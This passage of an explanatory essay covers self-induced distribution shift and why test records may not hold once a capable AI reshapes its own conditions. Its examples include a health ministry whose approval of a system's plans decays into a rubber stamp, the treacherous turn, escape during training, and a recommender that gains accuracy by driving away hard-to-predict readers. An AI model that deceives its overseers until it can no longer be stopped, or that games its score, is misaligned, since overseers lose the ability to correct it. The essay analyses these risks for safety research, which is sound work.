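# Self-induced distribution shift: how a superintelligence could change the world its training prepared it for

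## What is self-induced distribution shift?

Self-induced distribution shift occurs when a machine-learning system's own outputs or actions change the situations it encounters. For example, some hospitals use a model that estimates how likely a patient is to return soon after discharge, and staff arrange follow-up care for patients with high estimates. If the care works, the patient stays well and the predicted return never happens. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) discusses this model alongside one that predicts death. When the second model gives a patient a high chance of dying, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, which can then cause the death. In both cases, the model helps cause the records collected after its introduction to differ from those it learned from.

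A hospital model affects one decision about one patient at a time. A superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far outperforms people at almost every kind of intellectual work, would have many more ways to change the conditions it works under, and could keep changing them for as long as people relied on it.

A *distribution* is the range of situations or data a system encounters and how often each occurs. For the readmission model, it covers the mixes of age, diagnosis and home circumstances among discharged patients, how common each mix is, and how often patients with that mix are readmitted. The *training distribution* is the one the system learned from. During training, an algorithm adjusts the system to improve a score, which researchers call a *loss* if it measures error and lower is better, or a *reward* if higher is better. The result is a *policy*, the rule the system uses to choose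 an action in each situation (programmers can also write a policy by hand). A *disposition* is a learned tendency to act in a certain way in certain situations, such as seeking approval before a major step.

Much of machine learning theory assumes that a system's training cases and the cases it meets in use are drawn independently from the same distribution. This is called the i.i.d. assumption, short for "independent and identically distributed". *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose models, defines distribution shift as the failure of this assumption, when the training and test distributions are no longer the same.

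### Snow and brake lights

Much distribution shift is not caused by the system it affects. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that was trained on daytime images and then has to work at night. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), which named the self-induced kind, describes a program that predicts car crashes and was trained on summer data but is now used when roads are snowy. This shift is external because winter would have come without the program.

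Krueger and his co-authors define *auto-induced distributional shift*, or ADS, as distributional shift that an algorithm's behaviour causes. The test is whether the distribution would still have changed without the system. In one of their examples, a system warns drivers of imminent collisions. When a driver brakes in response, the collision does not happen, so the warning makes its own forecast wrong. Over many cars and months, situations that used to end in crashes come to end in braking.

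Nobody would want to prevent that shift, because the alert was meant to reduce collisions. Krueger and colleagues treat ADS as neither good nor bad in itself and ask whether the change serves the system's purpose. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and collecting reward, some self-induced shift is normally part of the task. For example, a robot that learns to leave a room should stop encountering its walls.

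Even wanted shift can make the resulting data misleading. The same paper cites a medical model that assigned asthma patients a lower risk from pneumonia than other patients. The asthma patients had done better because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that relied on the model's estimate and treated them less aggressively would remove the cause of their better outcomes. A collision alert system retrained on records of its own successes could fail similarly, because those records would include many dangerous approaches that ended harmlessly but might omit the warnings that prevented collisions.

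A related area of research is *performative prediction*, where publishing or using a forecast changes the outcome it predicts. ADS is somewhat broader because it also covers systems that act without forecasting anything.

### Who comes, and what they want

Distribution shift can change which cases arrive or what the right answer is for a given case. Krueger and colleagues explain both with a news recommender, a program that chooses which articles to show each reader. If x is the reader and y is the article the reader clicks, P(x) describes how often each kind of reader visits. The recommender has to learn P(y | x), the probability of each click given the reader.

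*Covariate shift* is a change in P(x). A news outlet that runs inflammatory stories may attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones, which changes the readership even if no individual's taste changes. *Concept shift* is a change in P(y | x). The same people keep visiting, but their interests change. The paper cites evidence that exposure to a fake news story makes people see it as more accurate, and assumes that their interest in such content rises too.

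The hospital cases include both kinds of shift. Fybish and Susnjak note that a triage system, which ranks patients by urgency, may alter who arrives and when without changing the medical relation between symptoms and conditions, which would be covariate shift. The readmission model produces concept shift because its predictions set off interventions, so patients with the same features as before now have different outcomes. Surveys list a further form, *label shift*, in which the frequency of each outcome changes but the typical features of a case with that outcome do not. In a flu epidemic, for example, more patients have flu, but the typical symptoms of flu stay the same.

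The form of a shift affects how hard it is to repair. After a covariate shift, what the system learned about each kind of case remains true, although it may have learned too little about cases that used to be rare. After a concept shift, some of what it learned is false. *Available Guardrails* (2026) measured a related difference in systems that may decline to answer when they are unsure. One test used CLINC, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant, some of them out of scope. When out-of-scope requests made up 30% of the traffic, which is a label shift, precision under the old answering rule fell to 0.753. Reweighting the data to match the new mix exactly restored precision to 0.935, but coverage, the share of requests the system answered, dropped to 0.455.

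Changes in the relation between request and outcome did more damage. If the requests look the same as before, comparing old and new ones doesn't show what to correct. At a shift severity of 5%, fresh labels restored precision to 0.913 only by roughly halving coverage. At 10%, the recalibrated system answered no requests. Monitoring was also slow, detecting only 11.3% of a 2.5% shift of this kind within 2,000 probes. The system did not cause the shifts in these tests, but I see no reason why a self-induced shift of the same form would be easier to detect.

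### Three routes

A system can shift its distribution by acting on the world, by prompting people and institutions to adapt to it, or by supplying training data for later versions. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) reviewed 24 papers on automated decisions and sorted the feedback loops by which part of the process a decision changes. Their cases illustrate all three routes.

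Acting on a model's prediction can change the outcome, even if the person affected doesn't know the model exists. When a model rates a loan applicant as likely to default and the bank charges a higher interest rate as a result, the larger payments make default more likely. An AI agent that maintains a company's software changes its own future inputs more directly, because it later works with files it has rewritten.

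Adaptation happens when people change their behavior in response to a system. Some non-native speakers stop using voice assistants because the assistants work less well for them. Applicants from a group with low admission rates at a college may stop applying. Other people adapt to get a particular result. Fybish and Susnjak describe a patient who knows that "high-risk" cases receive extra care and so exaggerates symptoms in the discharge interview. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes attackers who change the patterns that spam and fraud detectors rely on.

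The training-data route does not require the world to change. Predictive policing software records crime only where police patrol, so the recorded distribution can drift while the true crime rate stays level. Hiring software likewise gets data only on the skills of people the company hired. Pagan and colleagues note that this loop does not exist if new cases enter the training set regardless of the decision. Where the loop does exist, it can compound the other effects. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) warns that self-induced shift can deepen over repeated rounds of training on preferences that earlier rounds altered.

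The voice assistant combines two of these routes. Once non-native speakers leave, the developer collects recordings mostly from native speakers, so the next model fits the remaining users even more closely. Non-native speakers who try it again then have a worse experience. The developer may not notice, because its error counts don't include people who have left.

### Untested conditions and gains from change

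A system that changes its own distribution can go wrong in two ways. It can reach conditions in which nobody has tested its dispositions, and it can score better by causing the change than by doing its task.

A system can create conditions that its developers never tested. Suppose developers train an assistant to seek approval before major steps, and in every training case a human supervisor is available. The assistant's work then reorganises the company until nobody holds that role. The assistant might seek approval from someone else, stop seeking it, or keep seeking it as an empty formality. Tests from the old arrangement cannot show which will happen. Mathematical guarantees have the same limit. Those in *Available Guardrails* apply only to the distribution on which its researchers certified the system.

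Under unfamiliar conditions, a system could fail because it loses skill or because it pursues the wrong aim. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, illustrates the difference with a game. An aligned but weak player tries to win and may lose, while a capable but poorly aligned player achieves something other than winning. Competent pursuit of the wrong aim is probably harder to spot, because the system still appears to work.

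A system can improve its score by changing its inputs, even if the change brings nothing unfamiliar. Suppose a recommender correctly predicts the clicks of half its readers 90% of the time and those of the other half 50% of the time. If both halves visit equally often, its accuracy is 70%. If the less predictable half leave, its accuracy rises to 90%, though it has learned nothing. Krueger and colleagues call this a form of cheating, because the algorithm changed the task its designers meant it to solve. The designers specified accuracy as the goal but didn't restrict how to achieve it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue similarly in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that training a recommender for long-term results creates a direct incentive to shift the preferences of readers who stay, so that they are easier to satisfy.

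Either problem can occur without the other. OpenAI's book summariser, described in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), met unfamiliar inputs as a by-product of its procedure and gained no advantage from them. The model condenses passages, then condenses the resulting summaries, and so on up a tree until one summary covers the whole book. Each model had trained on inputs that a different model wrote, so when it ran the full procedure, its own summaries fell outside its training distribution. The researchers called this auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) and considered it more severe late in a book and high in the tree, though they did not measure it systematically.

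The recommender that loses its hard-to-predict readers is the reverse case, because its conditions become more familiar as its score improves. Krueger and colleagues built a toy simulation to study when learning methods exploit such gains. In it, ten types of reader typically dwindled to one after a few hundred steps. The remaining readers' interests also drifted, but towards the articles the recommender was already showing them.

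Solving one of these problems may not solve the other. Even if a system kept its skill and good dispositions in every possible condition, a badly chosen score could still improve when difficult users left. If their departure no longer improved the score, the system could still change the world by accident, because, as Krueger and colleagues point out, removing the incentive for a behaviour is different from prohibiting it.

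## Why might a superintelligence change its own conditions so much?

People would probably ask a superintelligence to change the world it works in, so it would not need a hidden motive to do so. The owners of a system that outperforms every human researcher will want new medicines, cheaper energy and better-run hospitals. Providing these would be a large part of its job, and each would leave it working in less familiar conditions.

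The argument that this undermines testing has five steps:

1. Developers train and test a system on conditions that exist before it goes into use, or on simulations of them.
2. A very capable system with large tasks changes technology, institutions and people's habits.
3. These changes reach the system as inputs, through the cases it handles, the people who supervise it and the records it learns from.
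4. Developers observed its good behaviour only on the old inputs.
5. Their tests therefore give no statistical guarantee about its behaviour on the new ones.

The last step rests on a point about sampling that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, explains with two barrels in *Context disaster*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. Random draws from barrel A support a probabilistic guarantee about further draws from barrel A but not about draws from barrel B, though they may still be evidence about B if the barrels are alike. The argument also needs a substantive reason to think that the barrels differ, because the sampling point alone applies to anything. Strictly speaking, measurements of the electron's mass before 1 January 2017 come from a different barrel than measurements after that date, but nobody worries about this because nobody has a reason to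 expect a difference. Steps 2 and 3 provide such a reason, since the system itself helps to determine what is in barrel B.

A clean test record is not enough on its own to justify trusting a system that later changes the conditions it was tested under. This is true even without malice or incompetence. Such a system won't necessarily misbehave. A disposition to seek approval might be general enough to survive any change in who gives that approval, and tests under many different arrangements would be some evidence of that.

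### A century in a decade

The strength of step 2 depends on how far and how fast AI could change the world. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years once it can do the work of human researchers.

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. On the paper's figures, AI research effort, measured by the number of human researchers needed to match it, grows at least 25-fold a year, because running a model of a given ability gets about ten times cheaper each year and the hardware for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Total research effort grows slowly while AI contributes little, but once AI contributes as much as humans do, the total starts to grow at something like AI's rate.

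More effort doesn't bring proportionally more progress. Easy discoveries come first, and researchers who work in parallel get in each other's way. With both effects in the model, a century in a decade requires research effort to grow about 600-fold over the ten years, a little under a doubling each year. In the paper's conservative scenario, power shortages have stopped training runs from growing, and AI does not set off a self-sustaining loop of improvements to its own software. Effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade, enough for more than three hundred years of progress at current rates. The paper then allows for slow physical experiments and scarce equipment by raising the requirement to 10,000-fold, and still finds a century in a decade more likely than not. (One passage gives the conservative growth as ten billion-fold where the paper's own table has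 ten million. Even the smaller figure exceeds the requirement a thousand times over.)

That margin is less safe than it looks. The allowance for everything physical is a single factor of ten, which is a guess, and the model depends on how well enormous numbers of AI researchers can work in parallel. A July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *The future of AI* page argues that even with millions of virtual researchers, the ability to divide, coordinate and recombine their work may cap progress. But step 2 requires much less than a century of progress in a decade. If technology advances by thirty years during a system's ten years in service, that is enough to make its original tests out of date.

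The speed-up would also be uneven. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that mathematics and computer science will speed up more than drug trials, and that human deliberation will hardly speed up at all. It compares this to a century of ordinary technological change in which people were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. If humans supervised an AI system, they would therefore be among the slowest parts of its surroundings to adjust.

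These estimates cover all AI together. Under the previous section's test, a shift is self-induced if it would not have happened without the system. If thousands of systems contributed, most of this upheaval would have happened without any one of them, so it would be external to each. It would be self-induced for a superintelligence that did most of the world's research itself, or for a family of near-identical copies if we count them as one system.

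### Approval without a check

Under new conditions, a system can remain just as skilled while its good behaviour no longer serves its purpose. Suppose a government lets a superintelligence run the national health service, provided it gets the health ministry's approval before any major change. The system learned this rule in training and passed every test of it.

At the start, the ministry has its own statisticians, its own data, and doctors who disagree with the system when they have reason to. Suppose the system submits 100 plans a year, and 10 of them contain a serious flaw. The ministry catches 8 of those 10 and wrongly rejects 5 of the 90 sound plans. It approves 87 plans, of which 85 are sound. Review has raised the share of sound plans from 90% of those submitted to almost 98% of those approved. These figures are invented, but any reviewer who does better than chance will raise the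 share of sound plans.

The system's analyses are better than the ministry's and arrive in minutes, so the ministry stops commissioning its own. It doesn't replace the statisticians who retire, universities train fewer of them, and new officials learn the subject from the system's briefings. Fifteen years later, the ministry judges each plan by reading the system's analysis of it. Since the system submits only plans that its own analysis supports, the ministry approves all 100. An approved plan now has a 90% chance of being sound, the same as before review.

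The rule requiring approval is still in force, and the system has always followed it, without misleading an official or exceeding its authority. But the officials' approval no longer adds any information to what the system supplied.

This can happen even if the system is still competent. If the system has meanwhile cut the number of flawed plans from 10 in 100 to 1, patients are better off than they were under the old ministry, which approved 87 plans, 2 of them flawed. That is a serious reason not to mind that the ministry can no longer catch flawed plans. But the loss matters where the system is wrong in a way it cannot detect, or where its aims have diverged from the public's, because the ministry was there to catch those cases.

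The training falls short because it doesn't determine whether the system learns to get the ministry's approval or to submit to an independent check. The ministry was independent in every training case, so both dispositions led to the same actions, and no test under those conditions could distinguish them. Fifteen years later, they lead to different actions. A system disposed to get approval would carry on, while one disposed to submit to an independent check would notice that its reviewers were repeating its own analysis, and might ask for an outside audit or for money to rebuild the ministry's staff.

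*A central AI alignment problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that capabilities generalise better than alignment, meaning that a system's skills survive new conditions more reliably than its good aims. The health service example suggests one possible reason. If the system misjudges how an epidemic will spread, hospital admissions soon expose the mistake, but they don't show whether approval is still a real check. The example is milder than the claim, though, because the system kept following the rule in the new conditions, even though this no longer served the rule's purpose.

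### Context disasters

*Context disaster* is Yudkowsky's term for a broader family of failures, in which a system behaves well while it is weak or tightly restricted, but the same way of making decisions gives bad results once it is more capable or has more freedom. He was answering what the philosopher John Danaher called the "safety test objection", which holds that rigorous testing in a constrained environment before release should ensure that an AI is friendly. Arbital sorts the foreseeable ways such testing could fail into three classes, and a system's own actions play a different role in each.

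The class called *more options, more problems* can arise without any change in the system's goal. Its standard example is an AI whose goal is to make people smile. While the AI is weak, it can only do this by performing its tasks well. Later it finds that it can tickle people, and the programmers block that. Later still, it could give them heroin. Let U be what the system pursues and V what people value, with V = 0 if the system is never switched on. In this class, choosing the policy with the highest U gives an outcome with V above zero when the set of policies is narrow, but below zero when the set is wider. A wider set contains more policies for which U overstates V, and a search for the highest U tends to find them. A system can bring about this class more directly than the others, because each technology it invents and each resource it gains adds policies to the set. For example, an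 AI could design a new drug and then give it to people to make them smile.

In a *treacherous turn*, the system knows that its aims differ from its programmers' and behaves as they wish until they can no longer stop it. Its actions can create the opportunity, for instance by making it indispensable, but the hidden aim was already there during testing. The outside world doesn't have to change first, because the system may become clever enough to see an option it had always had.

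The remaining class, *revving into the red*, covers cases where some part of the system behaves strangely under much heavier computation or stronger optimisation. The cause is internal, so a system could trigger this behaviour by acquiring more computing power or rewriting its own software, but changes to hospitals or laws would have little to do with it.

The health ministry example doesn't fit any of these well. Asking for approval, which the system could already do, came to mean something else. The system gained no dangerous new option and deceived nobody, and its internal workings stayed normal. Yudkowsky defines a context change by the AI's gain in capability, but a system of constant capability can cause the ministry's decline just by staying in use long enough for people to arrange their work around it.

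All three classes also assume that one decision system persists across the change. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* drops that assumption. The post argues that an AI may start out with largely benign motives and develop dangerous ones during use, which then become widespread. It describes this as the most plausible near-term route to AI that consistently works against its developers. If this is right, step 4 of the argument is too optimistic, because conditions after deployment could change the disposition itself as well as expose it to untested conditions.

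### When other actors push back

The position paper *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual way of building AI leaves out how people, companies and other AI systems respond to a powerful system. It opens with an imagined Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing AI reservation systems have learned to make phantom bookings so that their users always get a table. The restaurants' own AIs respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms adjust to the fake demand. Fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people cannot eat out, even though every system is doing its task well.

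A *solipsistic* design assumes that the world generates data regardless of what the system does, that the data in use resemble the data in training, and that other agents are part of the environment, to be predicted and exploited. The *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical description of an agent's task, builds in the first assumption. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, a factor that gives later rewards less weight, and a rule P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. That rule and the rewards stay the same whatever policy π the agent follows.

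Once a policy is in use, others observe it and adapt, so the transition rule becomes P_π(s′ | s, a), which depends on the policy. Trivedi and colleagues call this *endogenous non-stationarity*, and they include changes in rewards that arise the same way. The same action now leads to a different result because people react to it differently, even though physics hasn't changed. For example, a phantom booking secures a table only until restaurants respond by overbooking.

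Endogenous non-stationarity is narrower than self-induced shift. It means that the same action in the same state comes to have different results because other agents have adapted. Self-induced shift also includes changes in which states an agent meets, and an agent can cause those even in an ordinary Markov decision process, as a robot does when it learns to leave a room. A superintelligence that rebuilt the power grid with its own robots could shift its distribution enormously without causing any endogenous non-stationarity.

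People, institutions and algorithms all adapt. Pilots who rely on autopilot can lose flying skill, so the automation then operates alongside less capable pilots. When tax agencies use algorithms to choose which returns to audit, taxpayers change how they file, and the agencies then revise their rules. Smart-grid devices that respond to the same price signal can all switch on and off together, causing peaks in the demand they were meant to smooth.

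The authors measure the effect by the *train-test-deploy gap*:

Gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_deploy(π)

J is the policy's expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. J_train uses the dynamics in the historical data, and J_deploy uses the dynamics the policy itself causes. The gap can be negative, meaning the policy does better in use than in testing. This happens if a recommender's hardest-to-predict readers leave, so a system can outperform its tests without being healthy.

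The paper's boldest claim is that optimisation by one party can be *self-undermining*. Let θ stand for the adjustable settings of a policy. The property holds at θ if the change that improves training performance fastest makes deployment performance worse. The derivation uses the chain rule of calculus to split the effect of a change in θ into two parts:

dJ_deploy/dθ = (direct effect, with others' policies fixed) + Σ_j (∂J_deploy/∂π_j) × (dπ_j/dθ)

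The sum runs over every other actor j. Each term multiplies the effect of that actor's policy on the deployer's reward by how strongly the actor responds. Suppose a small step in θ would gain the deployer 3 units of reward if nobody reacted, but the others react by 2 units, and each unit lowers the deployer's reward by 2. The net change is 3 − (2 × 2) = −1. Measured on training data, in which nobody reacts, the step raises reward by 3, but in use it lowers reward by 1.

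Four conditions lead to this result. The other actors respond in whatever way is best for them, and their responses vary smoothly with θ. If the others' behavior stayed fixed, an improvement in training would also be an improvement in use. The others' adaptations harm the deployer. If their responses are strong enough, this harm outweighs the improvement the deployer would have gained had they not adapted.

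The result depends mainly on the condition about harm. If the adaptations help the deployer, the second part is positive, and a stronger response makes the policy do better than training predicted. Because the size of the response doesn't determine its sign, the derivation shows how self-undermining can happen, but not that it usually does or that it must get worse as capability rises. The paper does predict that it will get worse, with more capable systems provoking adaptations that arrive as sharp changes of regime. That prediction is hard to reconcile with a proof that requires responses to vary smoothly.

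The health ministry adapted by no longer objecting, so plans went through faster and the system's measured performance rose. Trivedi and colleagues define a system as self-undermining only if its performance in use falls, so by that definition this system did not undermine itself. Yet they also treat lost human skill as a sign of the self-undermining property. They describe the danger more exactly elsewhere in the paper, where they say that people need skills, information and engagement to exercise meaningful authority. Without these, people keep only the formal authority to intervene, as the ministry did.

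Another idea in the paper does apply to the ministry. A society can settle into any of several stable arrangements, some much better than others, and a powerful system can shift it from one to another. *Equilibrium selection risk* is the welfare lost when the new arrangement is worse. Even a perfectly aligned system could cause such a loss, and habits, infrastructure and network effects can then make the old arrangement hard to recover. The ministry, for example, would have to train new statisticians before it could go back to relying on them.

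The paper is about many actors who adapt to one another, so its results do not automatically apply to one dominant system. If a superintelligence were so powerful that nobody else's behaviour affected its outcomes much, the sum in the derivation would be close to zero and self-undermining would fade. That would not show that the system is safe, because its training did not include a world in which other people's responses no longer affect its outcomes.

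### Is the shift only a symptom?

Some researchers doubt that distribution shift explains much about dangerous AI. The disagreement is clearest in an exchange under Dewey's forum post *My understanding of the alignment problem*. He names two main problems. In *evaluation breakdown*, a model's behaviour becomes too sophisticated for its evaluators to judge. In *high-level distribution shift*, the broader situation changes and the model's behaviour changes with it, but the model remains competent because the basic workings of the world stay the same. One of his examples is a model that commits fraud once it can get away with it.

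Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected to the second problem. He argued that a model could stay in one environment and grow more intelligent until it noticed that a treacherous turn was possible. In their ancestral environment, humans evolved the skills and goals that make them dangerous to other species, and then used them to change their environments. The shift was therefore a result of what made humans dangerous, not the cause. He added that the concept doesn't narrow anything down, since everything in the real world shifts all the time.

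Dewey replied that both cases fit his framework. If a model misbehaves in use, either it behaved that way in training and nobody recognised the harm, or its training didn't include similar enough situations. For evolution, he imagined overseers who wanted humans to be harmless to other animals. They would have watched humans only in the ancestral environment, and humans then created situations the overseers had never checked. Ngo answered that this definition makes any catastrophe a distribution shift, since no catastrophe occurred in training. He compared the approach, in an analogy he admitted was unfair, to blaming human dangerousness on people having moved to new places, and said that cognition drives the danger.

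A treacherous turn during training supports Ngo's side. In this scenario, a system breaks out before anyone has decided to deploy it. It first gets smarter, and it may also covertly influence its surroundings a little. The distribution shifts substantially only when the system carries out its plan. That shift is self-induced and comes after the plan, so an account that began with the shift would leave out what led to it.

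Ngo therefore seems right about the explanation when a system has hidden aims. But in the health ministry example, there is no dangerous cognition to find. An inspector who could read the system's every thought would see the same sincere intention to get approval at the start and fifteen years later, even though the ministry had changed. Dewey's framing is also still useful in practice where Ngo is right, because developers need to know which situations their tests left out. The objection narrows the argument to systems that fail without having planned to.

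### Could it foresee the changes?

A superintelligence might try to predict how people will respond to it and plan accordingly, but Trivedi and colleagues argue that such prediction has three limits, or "epistemic horizons", which more capability would not remove. First, large-scale use of a new system creates situations that have never existed, so past data cannot show what will happen in them. Second, people react to being predicted. Traders exploit a predictable pattern in prices until it disappears, and an epidemic forecast can turn out wrong because people stay at home after hearing it. Third, people, institutions and algorithms can behave in too many combinations for any model to track. A system that models others who are modelling it must also model their model of it, and so on without end. Wherever it stops, it assumes that somebody will not adapt any further.

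These points rule out complete prediction, but a system might manage with much less. A driver on ice can't forecast every skid but can stay on the road by correcting continually. A superintelligence that kept watching could likewise steer events it couldn't predict far ahead. The paper describes the coming adaptations as "uncertain in detail but predictable in kind", and knowing the kind might be enough for a plan. Markets are also an imperfect example. Their prices are hard to predict largely because traders compete with others of similar ability, and a lone superintelligence among humans would have no such competitors. The paper also cites language models that fail to coordinate in repeated games, and learning agents that keep finding unexpected exploits in multi-agent environments, but these are weak evidence about the limits of a system that outperforms people at nearly everything.

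A different weakness of the objection is that the ministry's problem was the system's disposition, which foresight alone would not have changed. The system could have forecast the year in which the last independent statistician would retire and done nothing about it, since its rule required only approval. Foresight protects people if the system also treats the loss of an independent check as a reason to act, and nobody tested whether it does.

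Trivedi and colleagues' second reply would hold even if prediction were perfect. They argue that in an open society, people affected by a decision must be able to challenge it, add what they know and demand reasons. A system that makes decisions by forecasting what everyone will do bypasses this process, and people who find an arrangement illegitimate resist it, work around it or leave. This is persuasive as a moral requirement, but it works as a safeguard only if people still object, and the officials in the ministry had stopped objecting.

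### Could it slow down, or make the world simpler?

A system could choose to shift its own conditions gradually. Developers would then have time to test it again under each new arrangement, and institutions could adjust or reverse course. Trivedi and colleagues note that developers can change a model in days while laws, skills and customs take months or years to change, so a slower pace would narrow that gap. Forethought's estimate of a century of progress in a decade assumes that nobody agrees to slow down.

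However, rivalry between companies or states could put anyone who slows down at a disadvantage, and a slow pace does not guarantee that anyone checks the changes. The ministry declined over fifteen years. Each retirement and cancelled study was sensible on its own, and no single year stood out as the time to stop. Extra time helps if someone independent uses it to check what is changing. If the system sets the pace, its willingness to wait is one more disposition that developers tested only under the old conditions.

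A superintelligence might also make its surroundings more familiar. Engineers lay level track so that trains run reliably, and a system in charge of hospitals could similarly standardize their equipment, records and procedures. The system would then make fewer mistakes from inexperience, which weakens the concern that changing its own conditions would make it less competent.

But a world can be easy to predict and still look nothing like the training distribution. Ten thousand identical hospitals would be predictable, yet no test would have included them. Uniformity can also leave no one who would notice an error. Trivedi and colleagues warn that a party that optimises may settle disagreements about values by pushing people towards conformity. The health ministry became more predictable as it deteriorated, until it approved every plan.

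### Goals that outlast their setting

If a superintelligence serves people for a very long time, its goals might drift even if each year's changes are small. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that this drift is avoidable. According to the paper, artificial general intelligence would make it technologically feasible to preserve detailed specifications of many kinds of values perfectly, far into the future, and to build institutions that would, with high probability, pursue those values competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The claim is about feasibility, and doesn't predict that anyone will do this or that the values would be good.

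If they are right, there is no reason to expect a system's aims to decay merely because time passes. That would answer part of the worry about dispositions changing during use, at least for a system designed to keep its aims stable.

A system whose goals stay the same still has to apply them to a changing world. People write goals in terms of things that exist at the time, such as a ministry, a patient or an approval. A system that kept the exact wording would have to decide what counts as the ministry once the ministry has merged with the system's own offices, and who counts as a patient once medicine has changed what people regard as illness. A detailed specification could include guidance for such cases or tell the system to consult people. But its writers would have to foresee which concepts will become unclear, leave the interpretation to the system, or rely on people whose judgement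 the system has helped to form.

Stability also preserves mistakes. If the specification requires approval where its writers meant an independent check, a perfectly stable system could keep collecting approvals indefinitely.

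## How do a system's own errors lead it into unfamiliar situations?

In the health ministry example, conditions changed over fifteen years while the system did its job. A system can also reach unfamiliar conditions within seconds, when a small mistake puts it in a situation where further mistakes are more likely.

This is easiest to see in *imitation learning*, where a system learns to copy an expert from records of the expert's actions. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) tested it in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. A person drove laps, and a program learned to predict the person's steering from the image on the screen. The laps were very similar, so they contained few examples of recovering from a mistake. When the program steered slightly wrong, the next image was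 less like those it had learned from, so its steering became less reliable, and the kart could fall off the track. Recording more laps didn't help, because the new laps looked like the old ones.

A program that learned to play Super Mario Bros. by imitating a planning algorithm had a similar problem. The algorithm always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The program often ended up right against an obstacle and stayed there, because no demonstration showed how to get unstuck.

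A learner trained to imitate an expert faces a self-induced covariate shift, because the expert's actions determined which situations came up in training, but the learner's own actions determine which ones come up in use.

### From one error to many

Suppose a learner has an error rate of e, meaning that it picks a different action from the expert's with probability e in the situations the expert encounters. Over a task of T steps, one might expect about T × e mistakes. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the total can instead grow with the square of T. If each step costs between 0 and 1, their bound is:

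cost of learner ≤ cost of expert + T² × e

There are tasks in which the extra cost really does grow this way, so nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions.

A small calculation shows where the square comes from. Let e be 0.001, and suppose that after a single error the system stays in unfamiliar situations for the rest of the task, where every step counts as bad. Step t is bad unless the system has avoided an error on all t steps, so the chance of a bad step is 1 − (1 − e)^t. These chances add up to about 4.9 bad steps in a task of 100 steps and 18.8 in a task of 200. Doubling the length almost quadruples the number of bad steps, because a longer task has more chances for a first error and more steps after it. The totals fall to only 0.1 and 0.2 if the system repairs each error at once, and to about 1 and 2 if each repair takes ten steps.

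The growth slows once most of the task is bad. Over 1,000 steps, about 368 are bad, and over 10,000 steps, about 90% are.

A superintelligence might make far fewer errors, but it would also take far more steps. If it had an error rate of one in a million and never recovered, about 37% of its first million steps would be bad on average. If it recovered from each error within ten steps, about ten of the million would be. A lower error rate therefore only postpones the problem, while the ability to recover keeps the share of bad steps small however long the system runs.

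These calculations are pessimistic in one respect, because they count every step in an unfamiliar situation as a failure. A system that generalises well would handle many such situations correctly.

### Teaching a learner to recover

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations. It then performs the task itself, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The developers add these labeled situations to the earlier data, train a new policy on the combined data, and repeat. If the kart has drifted to the edge of the track, the new data include the correct way to steer back.

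In the racing game, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off the track after 15 rounds. An earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which mixes many policies at random, produced one that still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds. In Mario, DAgger worked slightly better when the expert took control part of the time during the early rounds, because the learner playing alone filled the data with views of Mario stuck in the same place.

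The gains were smaller in a handwriting test, where the program read each word letter by letter and used its previous guess as a clue to the next letter. Accuracy rose from 83.6% with ordinary training to 85.5% with DAgger. The program's own output was only a small part of its input, so its mistakes could not take it very far from familiar data.

DAgger's guarantee replaces one factor of T with a number u:

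cost of learner ≤ cost of expert + u × T × e + a constant

Here e is the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations collected, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the original.

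The training method must also be *no-regret*, meaning its average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. The learner must be able to represent a policy that does well across the collected situations, and the number of rounds it needs grows roughly in proportion to u × T.

DAgger needs an expert who knows the right action in situations that the learner has created, and this is the hardest condition for a superintelligence to meet. A person can say how to steer a kart back from the edge, but nobody has run a health service that a superintelligence has redesigned, and the ministry officials who might act as experts learned the subject from the system's own briefings. DAgger also needs the learner to visit bad situations so that the expert can label the right actions there. The game puts a fallen kart back on the track, but there may be no way to restore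 an institution that has lost its staff.

### Does a longer task have to go worse?

The calculation above held the error rate fixed as the task became longer. But longer demonstrations also contain more of the expert's decisions, so the learner may make fewer errors per step. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that under certain conditions this removes the quadratic growth, even when no expert corrects the learner.

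Their result applies to learners trained with *log loss*, which penalises a learner by the logarithm of 1/p when it gave probability p to the action the expert took. Developers of language models commonly use it. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the learner's shortfall in total reward compared with the expert is at most:

8R × ln(2M/δ) / n

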